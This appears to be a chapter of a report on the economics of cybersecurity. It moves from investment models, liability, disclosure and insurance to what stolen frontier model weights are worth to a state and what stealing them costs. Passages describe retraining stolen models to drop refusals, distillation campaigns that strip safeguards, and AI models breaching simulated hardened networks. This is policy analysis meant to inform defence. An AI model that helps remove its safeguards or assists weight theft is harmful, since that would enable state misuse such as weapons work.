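Some defences protect one firm by diverting attackers to another, so part of the first firm's gain is the second firm's loss. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) includes this diversion in its extensions of the Gordon–Loeb model.

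Diversion can lead firms to spend far too much. Suppose a thief will make one attack on whichever of two identical firms has the weaker defences, choosing at random if they are equal. A breach would cost the victim $400,000, and the other inputs are the same as in the Class I example. If neither firm spends anything, their combined expected loss is $200,000, and no level of spending would reduce their combined cost. But each firm can escape the attack by spending one dollar more than the other.

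No pair of fixed budgets is stable in this contest, because one of the firms can always gain by changing its own. In equilibrium, each firm picks a budget at random between about $41,400 and $182,800, so that the other can't reliably outspend it by a dollar. Each firm's spending and losses then total about $182,800 on average. The two firms together bear about $365,700, compared with $200,000 if both had ignored the threat.

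Whether a defence diverts attackers depends partly on whether they can see it. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 1998 study by Ayres and Levitt of LoJack, a hidden system for recovering stolen cars. Because thieves can't tell which cars have it, the system also protects owners who haven't bought it, so too few people buy it. A visible lock may only send the thief to the next car. This complicates Ebel and Mitra's advice about deterrence, because a firm that makes its defences visible to deter an attacker may also send the attacker to another target.

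### Liability

Lawmakers can get a firm to count external losses by making it pay for them. If the firm in the Class I example had to compensate outsiders in full, it would face a loss of $800,000 and spend the socially optimal $100,000. If it had to compensate them for only half of their losses, it would spend about $73,200. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, with protection priced at 250, suppose a firm had to pay for the breaches it passed on. Staying unprotected would then cost it at least 280 on average, so it would invest in protection.

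The comparison of banks in different countries is evidence that liability changes behaviour, though the countries also differed in other ways. Legal theorists recommend placing liability on whoever can best manage the risk, who may not be the person whose machine caused the harm. When thousands of hijacked computers flood a website, each computer contributes almost nothing to the attack, and the victim can't sue all the owners. Varian therefore proposed charging the operators of the networks where the traffic originates. These operators could press their customers to install protection or provide it as part of the subscription.

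Courts may already make firms pay for some of the harm that falls on others, and Farrow and Szanton examined legal cases to estimate how much. But Anderson and Moore judged in 2006 that software companies had passed most of the risks of their products to other people.

A tax or permit system would be an alternative to lawsuits. According to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution in 2000 and proposed a market in vulnerability credits, like the market in carbon credits. A regulator would find vulnerabilities harder to measure than chimney smoke, because many are unknown even to the people who wrote the software.

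### Disclosure

Buyers won't pay more for secure software if they can't tell it from insecure software. Anderson and Moore explain this with George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average of $1,500, but no one would sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to about $1,000. With software, even the maker often doesn't know how secure a program is.

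Publishing a flaw informs customers and gives the maker a reason to repair it, but it also informs attackers. Eric Rescorla argued that publication does little good when a program has so many flaws that removing one hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another. Evidence from FreeBSD, a free operating system, suggests otherwise. Andy Ozment found that different people were likely to find the same flaws in it, and he and Schechter found that the rate of new discoveries in its unchanged core fell over six years.

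Ashish Arora and colleagues, whose results Anderson and Moore also summarise, measured the effects of disclosing software flaws. Software makers repaired flaws faster once they were public. Attacks increased, but the number of reported vulnerabilities fell over time. These studies suggest that disclosure helps in the long run despite some harm in the short run. They concern software flaws and don't measure the effects of laws that require firms to announce breaches.

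Government agencies may have their own reasons to keep flaws secret. Anderson imagines an American intelligence agency that finds an exploitable flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency would get credit for its successful operations, and its superiors would probably never hear about foreign attacks that used the same flaw.

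### Insurance

An insurer could charge careless firms higher premiums and collect the loss data that security managers lack. In 2006, Anderson and Moore found that the cyber-insurance market was underdeveloped, and they drew on work by Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria to explain why. A firm's safety depends partly on systems that its insurer can't inspect. Many firms also run the same software, so one flaw can lead all of them to file claims at once.

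Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the breaches are independent, claims will usually be within a few million dollars of that figure. If instead one flaw would cause all 1,000 firms to be breached at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It needs large reserves for that year, so it charges higher premiums, and fewer firms buy cover.

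Even a well-functioning insurance market would only partly correct underspending on security. A policy that covers only the firm's own losses gives neither the firm nor the insurer a reason to consider harm to outsiders. The insurer has a reason to consider that harm only if the firm is liable for it and the policy covers that liability.

### Minimum standards and subsidies

A minimum standard works best where security depends on the weakest link. In the free-riding example, requiring both firms to spend $73,205 produces the best joint result. Under total effort, a lower minimum may achieve nothing. If B must spend $40,000, A cuts its budget from $100,000 to $60,000, and the total stays the same. Public spending can have a similar effect. Kunreuther and Heal cite Orszag and Stiglitz's model of the best size for a fire department, in which more government protection tends to reduce individual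 spending.

When a security standard has several levels, firms may stop at the lowest. In December 2025 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced a scheme that would rate suppliers' security from three to five stars. A firm can declare that it meets the three-star standard if a security expert confirms it, but four stars require certification by an outside body. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) simulates how firms would respond. In the model, firms without stars lose customers as the scheme spreads, and firms with more stars can reach more customers.

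In the simulation, three stars cost a firm 60,000 and four cost 75,000. Firms sought three stars once about 11% of the market had adopted the scheme, four at 66% and five at 98%. When Kanai and Matsuura lowered the cost of three stars to 50,000, firms joined earlier but never moved up. The basic rating had become so cheap that the extra customers a higher rating would bring no longer justified its added cost.

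That result depends on a narrow margin. At full adoption, the fourth star brings in 20,000 of extra business, but four stars cost firms about 20,600 more than three after including the difference in expected losses. If the cost of three stars fell only to 51,000, firms would still have a tiny incentive to move up to four. Kanai and Matsuura chose these numbers to make the ratings compete and didn't estimate them from data, so the simulation identifies a risk but doesn't show how likely it is.

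They also modelled the subsidy as lower spending, which weakens the firm's defences. A real subsidy would pay part of the bill and leave the defences intact, so they consider their estimate of its effect conservative. With their figures, a grant of 10,000 restricted to three-star firms would discourage progress even more, because moving up would then cost a firm about 23,300 more. If firms kept the grant when they earned a fourth star, the extra cost would be about 13,300 and they would again move up at 66% adoption.

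It isn't clear that the government should want firms to earn the fourth star. In the simulation, the fourth star costs 15,000 more than the third but reduces the firm's own expected loss by only about 1,700. The reduction would justify the expense only if a breach cost outsiders more than seven times as much as it cost the firm. Part of the reduction comes from attackers who see the higher rating and leave the firm alone, and society gains less if they attack a supplier with fewer stars instead.

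## What stolen frontier weights are worth to a state

A state can use stolen weights itself, so their market price is a poor measure of what the state gains. Much of the gain is strategic value, meaning power or security relative to its rivals.

The gain (G) also depends on what the state could have had without stealing anything:

G = value of the state's position with the weights − value of its position with the best alternative

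Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would have to spend $1 billion to train a model as good as the one it wants to steal. If training were its only alternative to theft, the theft could save it the whole $1 billion. But if it could buy a slightly weaker model, four months behind, for $100 million, the theft saves only $100 million. The rest of the theft's value is whatever the state gains from using the better model before the alternative catches up.

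### The parts of the gain

| Part of the gain | What the state gets | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost avoided | A finished model without paying for the computing, data and staff | A model trained on another model's answers, or a free one |
| Use without safeguards | A model that no longer refuses dangerous requests | A free model with its safeguards removed |
| Early access | A model that its developer has not released | None of comparable quality |
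| Faster AI research | Help in building the state's own next model | Access to a released model, under a false name if necessary |
| Denying a rival its lead | An end to the rival's exclusive use of the model | Faster progress at home |

Sella Nevo, who directed work on protecting model weights at RAND, cited estimates that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million and that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Both models date from 2023, and he expected costs to keep rising rapidly. A state that stole such a model's weights would save more than the computing cost, because these estimates leave out much of the cost of staff and infrastructure.

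Whoever steals the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't see how the stolen copy is used. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that the author says was written hastily, mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as possible uses.

The last part of the gain is unusual because the developer keeps its own copy, so its country loses only exclusive use of the model. A rival state might pay to end that exclusivity even if it had few plans for the model itself, for example to make sure that it could find software flaws as quickly as its opponent.

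Adding up the five parts would overstate the gain, because they overlap. Early access, for instance, is valuable largely because it speeds up research and shortens a rival's lead.

### Why resale is a weak motive

Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by offering a stolen model to the public. In his example, Russia has too few specialised AI chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the thief offered an unreleased model, the developer could release it too and undercut the thief.

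A public service would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond distinctively to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any service it suspected. He also thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, because being caught would harm their diplomatic relations.

A private sale to another government is more plausible, and Banerjee guesses that a buyer might pay $100 million or more. But few states would want to buy, and they could wait a few months for a free model of similar quality. A state that sold the weights would also give up part of its own advantage.

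### What the thief still needs

A stolen model is useless without computers to run it. Nevo regards running a model as a small obstacle compared with training one, because producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with a large language model usually costs less than half a cent, or less than $5,000 for a billion tokens. A small team of government hackers could therefore do a lot with modest hardware, but a state that wanted the model to assist millions of officials, or to do the work of thousands of researchers, would need large data centres.

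The thief also needs engineers who can get the model running. Banerjee says the weights reveal a model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, while Nevo says it can't always be fully inferred. Neither regards this as a serious barrier.

Building the next model is much harder, because the weights reveal little about the methods and data that produced them. Banerjee concedes that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might disclose some of those methods when asked, and that an intruder who could reach the weights has probably stolen other secrets too.

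### Distillation

A rival can copy part of a model's ability without breaking into its developer's systems. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This is a standard technique, but American AI companies forbid competitors to distill their models without permission.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. They also think the Chinese government probably knew, a weaker claim than that it gave the orders.

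The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what the substitute costs. The advisory also contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

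Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published more detailed figures. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says the campaign made Claude write out its reasoning, which Alibaba then used to train its Qwen models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment (The Business Times, *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude*, 2026).

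If each exchange cost ten cents, a price assumed for illustration, 151 million exchanges would cost about $15 million. Alibaba would still have to pay for training its own model. Anthropic is an interested party, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability passed from one model to the other. But Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

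Distillation can also provide some of the other benefits of stealing weights. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it, and Anthropic found that such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if few of the Claude exchanges it was trained on concern those subjects. Alibaba also used Claude directly for AI research, including work on model architecture.

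However, distillation works only if the attacker can query the model and get useful answers. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. Z.AI tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up when the safeguards interfered and turned to models it considered less well protected. Distillation is therefore weakest as a substitute for stealing weights when the target is an unreleased model or a closely guarded ability, which is probably what a state wants most.

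### Open models

A state can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which that model would have been level with the leading model. Epoch counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-scorings. When it instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

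Epoch says even this may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The lag also varies with the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed the lag in cyber capabilities as six to seven months. The best open model on that measure was GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Z.AI, the model's developer, ran a campaign to distil cyber skills from American models shortly before releasing it.

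If distillation helps open models keep up with frontier models, a developer that blocks it may widen the gap and make its own weights more valuable to steal.

### How quickly the value decays

Suppose a stolen model is worth g to the state for each month until a substitute catches up. If the substitute arrives T months after the model's release and the theft takes place d months after release, the theft is worth

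g × (T − d)

With a lead of four months, a theft on the day of release is worth 4g, and a theft two months later is worth 2g. For a theft before release, d is negative. The table compares three possible leads as an illustration, not an estimate.

| Lead at release | Theft three months before release | Theft at release | Theft two months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7g | 4g | 2g |
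| 6 months | 9g | 6g | 4g |
| 8 months | 11g | 8g | 6g |

The value may fall faster than this, because a model's advantage shrinks as substitutes improve. If its monthly value declined in a straight line from release to zero after four months, a two-month delay would eliminate three-quarters of the gain. Under either assumption, a defence that only delays the theft still reduces its value.

Nevo replies that the loss of value depends on what the thief wants. If countries are competing to have the best models, he agrees that the arrival of a better one soon afterwards matters, although he thinks a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He worries more about someone using a model to do something terrible. A model that could help to build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous a few months later, when its developer had a better one.

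Unlike a better successor, however, an open model that could do the same damage would remove the attacker's need to steal. The theft would then have brought the danger forward by the length of the stolen model's lead over open models, which might be long enough for a single attack.

### What past espionage was worth

The best measurements of state espionage come from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept a database of what its informants supplied. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial spying. Productivity here means output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.

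An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the method. The database lists 189,725 items received between 1970 and 1989, with dates, code names and keywords. The two economists used the keywords to match items to industries, then tested whether East German industries that received more information, relative to their output, gained on their West German counterparts in productivity over the next three years. A one-standard-deviation increase in information narrowed the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale.

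Spies might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up or fall behind. To check, Glitz and Meyersson looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, often for reasons that probably had nothing to do with East German plans. The estimated effect more than doubled, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that had not received the secrets, and found almost no sign of an effect.

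The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The 2017 version put the productivity gap at 189% in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without spying. Without it, East Germany's relative productivity would have been only about 2% or 3% lower, compared with the 13.3% published three years later. The 2017 estimates showed a much larger gain in electronics, where the gap was 416% instead of the 562% expected without espionage.

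Most of the benefit came from a small share of the stolen material. East German intelligence rated only 2.8% of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect. Items with average ratings had no measurable effect, but items with low ratings also seemed to help, which suggests that the ratings were unreliable. The think tank ITIF (2020), drawing on this research, reports a return of more than 500 to 1 on the cost of the spying. As with ROSI, such an average is a poor guide to the next operation, which might yield a thousand useless documents or one very valuable one. Frontier weights would be a single item with an unusually good chance of being valuable.

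Spying helped most in the industries where East Germany was already closest to the West. The effect in the closest quarter of industries was about six times that in the third quarter, and there was no clear effect in the furthest. If the same holds for AI, a state with strong domestic developers would gain the most from stolen weights, although it would also have the best substitutes for them. East German industries that relied on stolen information tended to do less of their own research, so part of the gain was offset by slower progress later.

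Other accounts are less favourable. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* uses the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, to question the economic value of the service's work. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017), stolen technology often led the Soviet Union to dead ends.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that copying weapons has become harder as they have become more complex, and no longer saves time or money. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite cyber-espionage.

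Their argument applies only partly to weights. Someone who steals the plans of a fighter still has to learn how to make its engines and materials, but stolen weights are a finished product that can be copied at almost no cost. To build a successor, however, the thief would have to learn how to train models. A state that never learned would have to steal again, probably from a developer that had improved its security.

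### A decisive prize or a short-lived asset

The evidence favours the view that a released model's weights are a short-lived asset. Rivals can already use the model through false accounts and distil much of its ability, and a free model of similar quality may be less than a year away. The main exception is a state that wants a restricted ability for one attack and can't wait for a free model.

The argument that stolen weights could be decisive rests on unreleased models that speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines one that makes research five times as fast, and says that stealing it would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. In four months, a developer with such a model would do research that used to take 20 months. A rival without it would do four months' worth, falling another 16 months behind. Stealing the model at the start would prevent that. The theft would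 be worth far more to the rival than four months' use of a better chatbot, but it wouldn't put the rival in front, because the developer would still have the model too.

That figure assumes that the model speeds up every part of research. If half of research time goes on experiments that must wait for chips, and the model makes only the other half five times as fast, research as a whole runs about 1.7 times as fast. In four months the developer would do 6.7 months of work, and the theft would save the rival from falling another 2.7 months behind, not 16. A rival with fewer chips than the developer would gain even less.

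## What it costs a state to steal weights

A state that wants stolen weights still has to set the gain against the attempt cost (c). For a criminal, c covered labour, tools and the expected punishment. A state's costs are similar but take different forms. Its hackers are on a permanent payroll, it uses the same tools against many targets, and its punishment is sanctions or a diplomatic quarrel instead of prison. The cost of one attempt is then

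c = w + DT + pf

where w is the spending on staff, computers and recruited insiders for that attempt. D is the chance that the attempt exposes the state's secret tools, and T is the cost of replacing them. As before, pf is the chance of punishment times the harm it does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt uses $2 million of staff time and other resources. It has a 25% chance of exposing tools that would cost $4 million to replace, and a 10% chance of provoking retaliation that would do $10 million of harm. The attempt costs $4 million on average, and half of that comes from risks that don't appear in any budget.

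### One more attempt and a standing service

The formula leaves out the cost of maintaining an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives some indications of that cost. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. States like these build up tools and access over many years and use them repeatedly, so one more attack costs them far less than it would from scratch.

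Suppose an intelligence service costs $1 billion a year to maintain and carries out 100 operations a year, each of which adds $4 million. The average operation costs $14 million. But the state pays the $1 billion whether or not the service attacks an AI developer, so only the $4 million matters to that decision. If the theft would be worth $100 million, an attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 4%. A defender who used the average cost would put the threshold at 14% and wrongly expect the state not to attempt a theft with a 10% chance of success.

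The lower threshold assumes that the service has people to spare. If its best team would have to give up another operation worth $20 million, the attempt costs $24 million and needs a 24% chance of success. A state with plenty of skilled hackers will therefore attack more readily than one with few, even if both pay the same salaries.

Reusing tools also lowers the cost of an attempt. In a RAND example, an analyst estimates that a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. If each use carries a 10% chance of discovery, as in Schechter and Smith's example, the attacker can expect about ten uses, at about $50,000 each. The real chance may be lower, since RAND says that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

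### RAND's attacker categories

RAND sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
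| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Each budget covers a single operation. At the two highest levels, the attacker also has a state's existing infrastructure, legal cover and ability to intercept communications, so these budgets are closer to w than to the full cost of the capability. RAND thinks the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

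RAND's researchers drew up these categories in consultation with experts and describe them as rough thresholds along a continuum. The budgets are all powers of ten, and RAND did not derive them from the accounts of real operations. An OC4 budget allows $100,000 per person for the year. An OC5 operation lasting two years would have $500,000 per person per year, so it must either pay much higher salaries or spend most of its money on other things. RAND doesn't break the total down.

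The evidence is also weakest for the attackers that matter most here. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the report agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. Many of those with national security experience said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The categories also assume a foreign attacker. A government willing to use its powers against a developer on its own soil would find the theft considerably easier.

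### Recruited insiders

An employee who already has access can save a state much of the work. RAND puts insiders in the same category as criminal groups, OC3, because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though insiders have far less money.

Becker's reasoning gives a rough price for a bribe. Suppose an employee sees a 20% chance of arrest and considers arrest as bad as losing $20 million. A risk-neutral employee would want at least $4 million, which is well within an OC4 budget. An employee who sympathised with the state, or whom the state could blackmail, would accept less. But an employee might report the approach, and the state could then face retaliation without having gained anything.

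In 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who rated human intelligence operations, including bribery and extortion, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. The experts were considering the theft of algorithmic insights, the methods used to build models, which an employee can remember. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an insider's help is probably less useful for stealing them.

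### What hacking for a state has cost

The US Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment*, made public in March 2025, alleges that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, charged China's security ministries between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more for analysing the contents. The indictment, which accuses two police officers and eight people who worked for i-Soon, also alleges that the company worked with at least 43 of the ministries' bureaus, had over 100 employees at times, and took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021.

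Those fees were for successes, so they also had to cover the failures. If one attempt in five succeeded, a fee of $75,000 would pay for at most $15,000 of work per attempt. In 2017 i-Soon allegedly targeted more than 100 email accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency without success. Some break-ins, though, yielded many inboxes at once. The indictment says one at an American religious organisation gave i-Soon access to the email of about 200 people. At the usual fees, these inboxes would have been worth $2 million to $15 million, although i-Soon still had to find a buyer.

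The threat of punishment doesn't seem to have added much to i-Soon's costs. According to the indictment, its employees understood that their work could lead to American sanctions and criminal charges, yet the hacking went on from about 2016 to 2023. Insurance Journal's *US Indicts Slew of Alleged Chinese Hackers, Sanctions Company Over Spy Campaign* (2025) reports that Washington also sanctioned a company. All ten defendants were still at large when the charges became public, according to Seed Daily, despite a reward of up to $10 million for information leading to their arrest. Using contractors also gave the ministries some protection by obscuring their involvement. The case is a poor guide to f, because a government might respond much more strongly to the theft of frontier weights than of email.

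Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges, is at the other extreme. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* describes a press report that it cost $1 billion to develop. The security writer Graham Cluley questioned that figure in *Stuxnet*. A commenter who agreed with him recalled that Ralph Langner, who had analysed the malware in detail, put the cost of developing something like it at a few million dollars. A blog comment is weak evidence, and the two figures may measure different things, since writing the code was only part of the operation. The attackers reportedly also recruited an engineer to carry the malware into the underground plant.

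Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compared the costs and benefits of Stuxnet for both sides and found that skilled labour, not technology, dominated the costs. The attackers' main expense was intelligence, because they had to learn how Iran ran its centrifuges, which engineers mostly keep in their heads. Slayton concludes that the attack probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months, compared with several years in the press report. But she adds that both sides valued the programme at much more than they spent, so high costs may not stop a determined state.

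*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, partly by making the damage look like the result of unreliable equipment. In the formula, the attackers accepted a higher w to reduce D and p.

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| One successfully hacked inbox, i-Soon's fee | $10,000 to $75,000 |
| One browser exploit, RAND's illustration | $500,000 |
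| Malware like Stuxnet, Langner's reported view | A few million dollars |
| Stuxnet, press reports | $1 billion |

The largest of these figures is 100,000 times the smallest, mainly because they cover different things. i-Soon did routine work and could spread the cost of its staff and tools over many customers. The price of an exploit covers one component of an attack. Stuxnet's developers had to pay for an attack on a single, well-guarded plant, learn how its machinery worked and keep the sabotage secret.

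Stealing weights probably costs a state less than damaging machinery, because the thief only has to copy information, which Slayton considers much cheaper. It probably costs more than breaking into an ordinary inbox, because a frontier developer should be much harder to break into and keeping the theft secret would add to the cost.

At the upper end of the range, theft may not be worthwhile for a state that only wants to avoid the cost of training. At $1 billion, a theft would have cost nearly 13 times the estimated $78 million of computing used to train GPT-4. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expects training runs to become more expensive than Stuxnet, but he thinks developers could still make weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate. A state would then have no financial reason to steal them, though it might still have a strategic one.

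### AI and the price of skilled work

If skilled labour is the main cost of an attack, AI models that can do the work should make attacks cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

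Using AI instead of a person saved only a modest amount at that point. Bowley takes cost figures from AISI's paper on earlier models in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*. The best run by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and completed 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so a run of the same length would have cost about $400. At 3 successes in 10, that is about $1,300 per success, and at 6 in 10 about $670. A person paid $100 an hour would cost $2,000.

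In December 2026, AISI published results for a harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no planted way in. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
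| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the test network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

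Both Astra models cost between $10 and $11 per hour of running time, and the newer one cost less overall because it finished sooner. By comparison, RAND's OC4 budget works out at about $50 per hour of human work, though it also has to cover other expenses.

These prices cover only the computing, and the test was easier than a real theft. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

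Cheap computing also doesn't reduce every part of c. In the $4 million example, suppose AI cuts the spending on the attempt by 90%, to $200,000. The total falls only to $2.2 million, because the risks of losing tools and provoking retaliation still account for $2 million. AI might also make tools cheaper to replace, since the Astra models built some of their own. If replacing them cost $1 million instead of $4 million, the attempt would cost $1.45 million, including $1 million for the risk of retaliation.

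A few hundred dollars matters less to a state than to a criminal. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that the cost of running a model is an important barrier mainly for non-state attackers with limited resources and many targets. For a state, the larger benefit of using a model may be that its best hackers no longer have to give up other operations to attack an AI developer. A state can also get better results by spending more on computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models and finds that each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau.

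A state would also need a model that doesn't refuse the work. Such a model may soon be easy to get. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects open-weight models could have comparable abilities in 2027.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, and AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances. Slayton notes that a defender, unlike an attacker, has complete access to its system, and that attack and defence require very similar skills. A frontier developer can also test its defences with a new model before anyone outside has access to it.

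This head start can be short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview within a month of its announcement. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. A July 2026 paper, *Beyond Success Rate*, compares the costs of AI agents for attack and for defence, and argues that defensive agents still need to improve.

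In the invented example, AI lowered the cost of an attempt from $4 million to $1.45 million. If the weights are worth $100 million to the state, the attack is now profitable on average when its chance of success is above 1.45%, down from 4%. To keep the attack unprofitable, the developer has to cut the attacker's chance of success by nearly two-thirds. If the developer can use AI to do this at no extra cost, the two effects cancel out. If AI also makes the attacker better at breaking in, the developer has to improve its defences further to keep the attack unprofitable.

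Researchers don't yet know which side gains more from AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews arguments for both sides without reaching a conclusion, and finds no consensus even on which side had the advantage before AI. AISI's tests can't settle the question because nobody was defending the networks. AISI plans to add active defenders to future tests.

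## Which parts of the models fail against a state

Gordon and Loeb state that their model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets". This exclusion depends on the asset, not the attacker. They explain that a catastrophic loss would make risk neutrality unrealistic and would be hard to estimate anyway. Frontier weights belong to companies, but a state that stole them could do harm on a national scale, so the exclusion applies to them at least in part.

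Some assumptions unrelated to the size of the loss also fail when the attacker is a state. In some cases the formula is sound, and the defender can replace the numbers for a criminal with numbers for a state. In others, no one can supply the number that the formula needs.

### A fixed threat

The one-sided model treats the chance of an attack as a constant. Methods for protecting American infrastructure against terrorism have similarly scored each target by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. This product is equivalent to Gordon and Loeb's expected loss, vtλ. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argued that such methods, including one used by the Department of Homeland Security, can misdirect spending.

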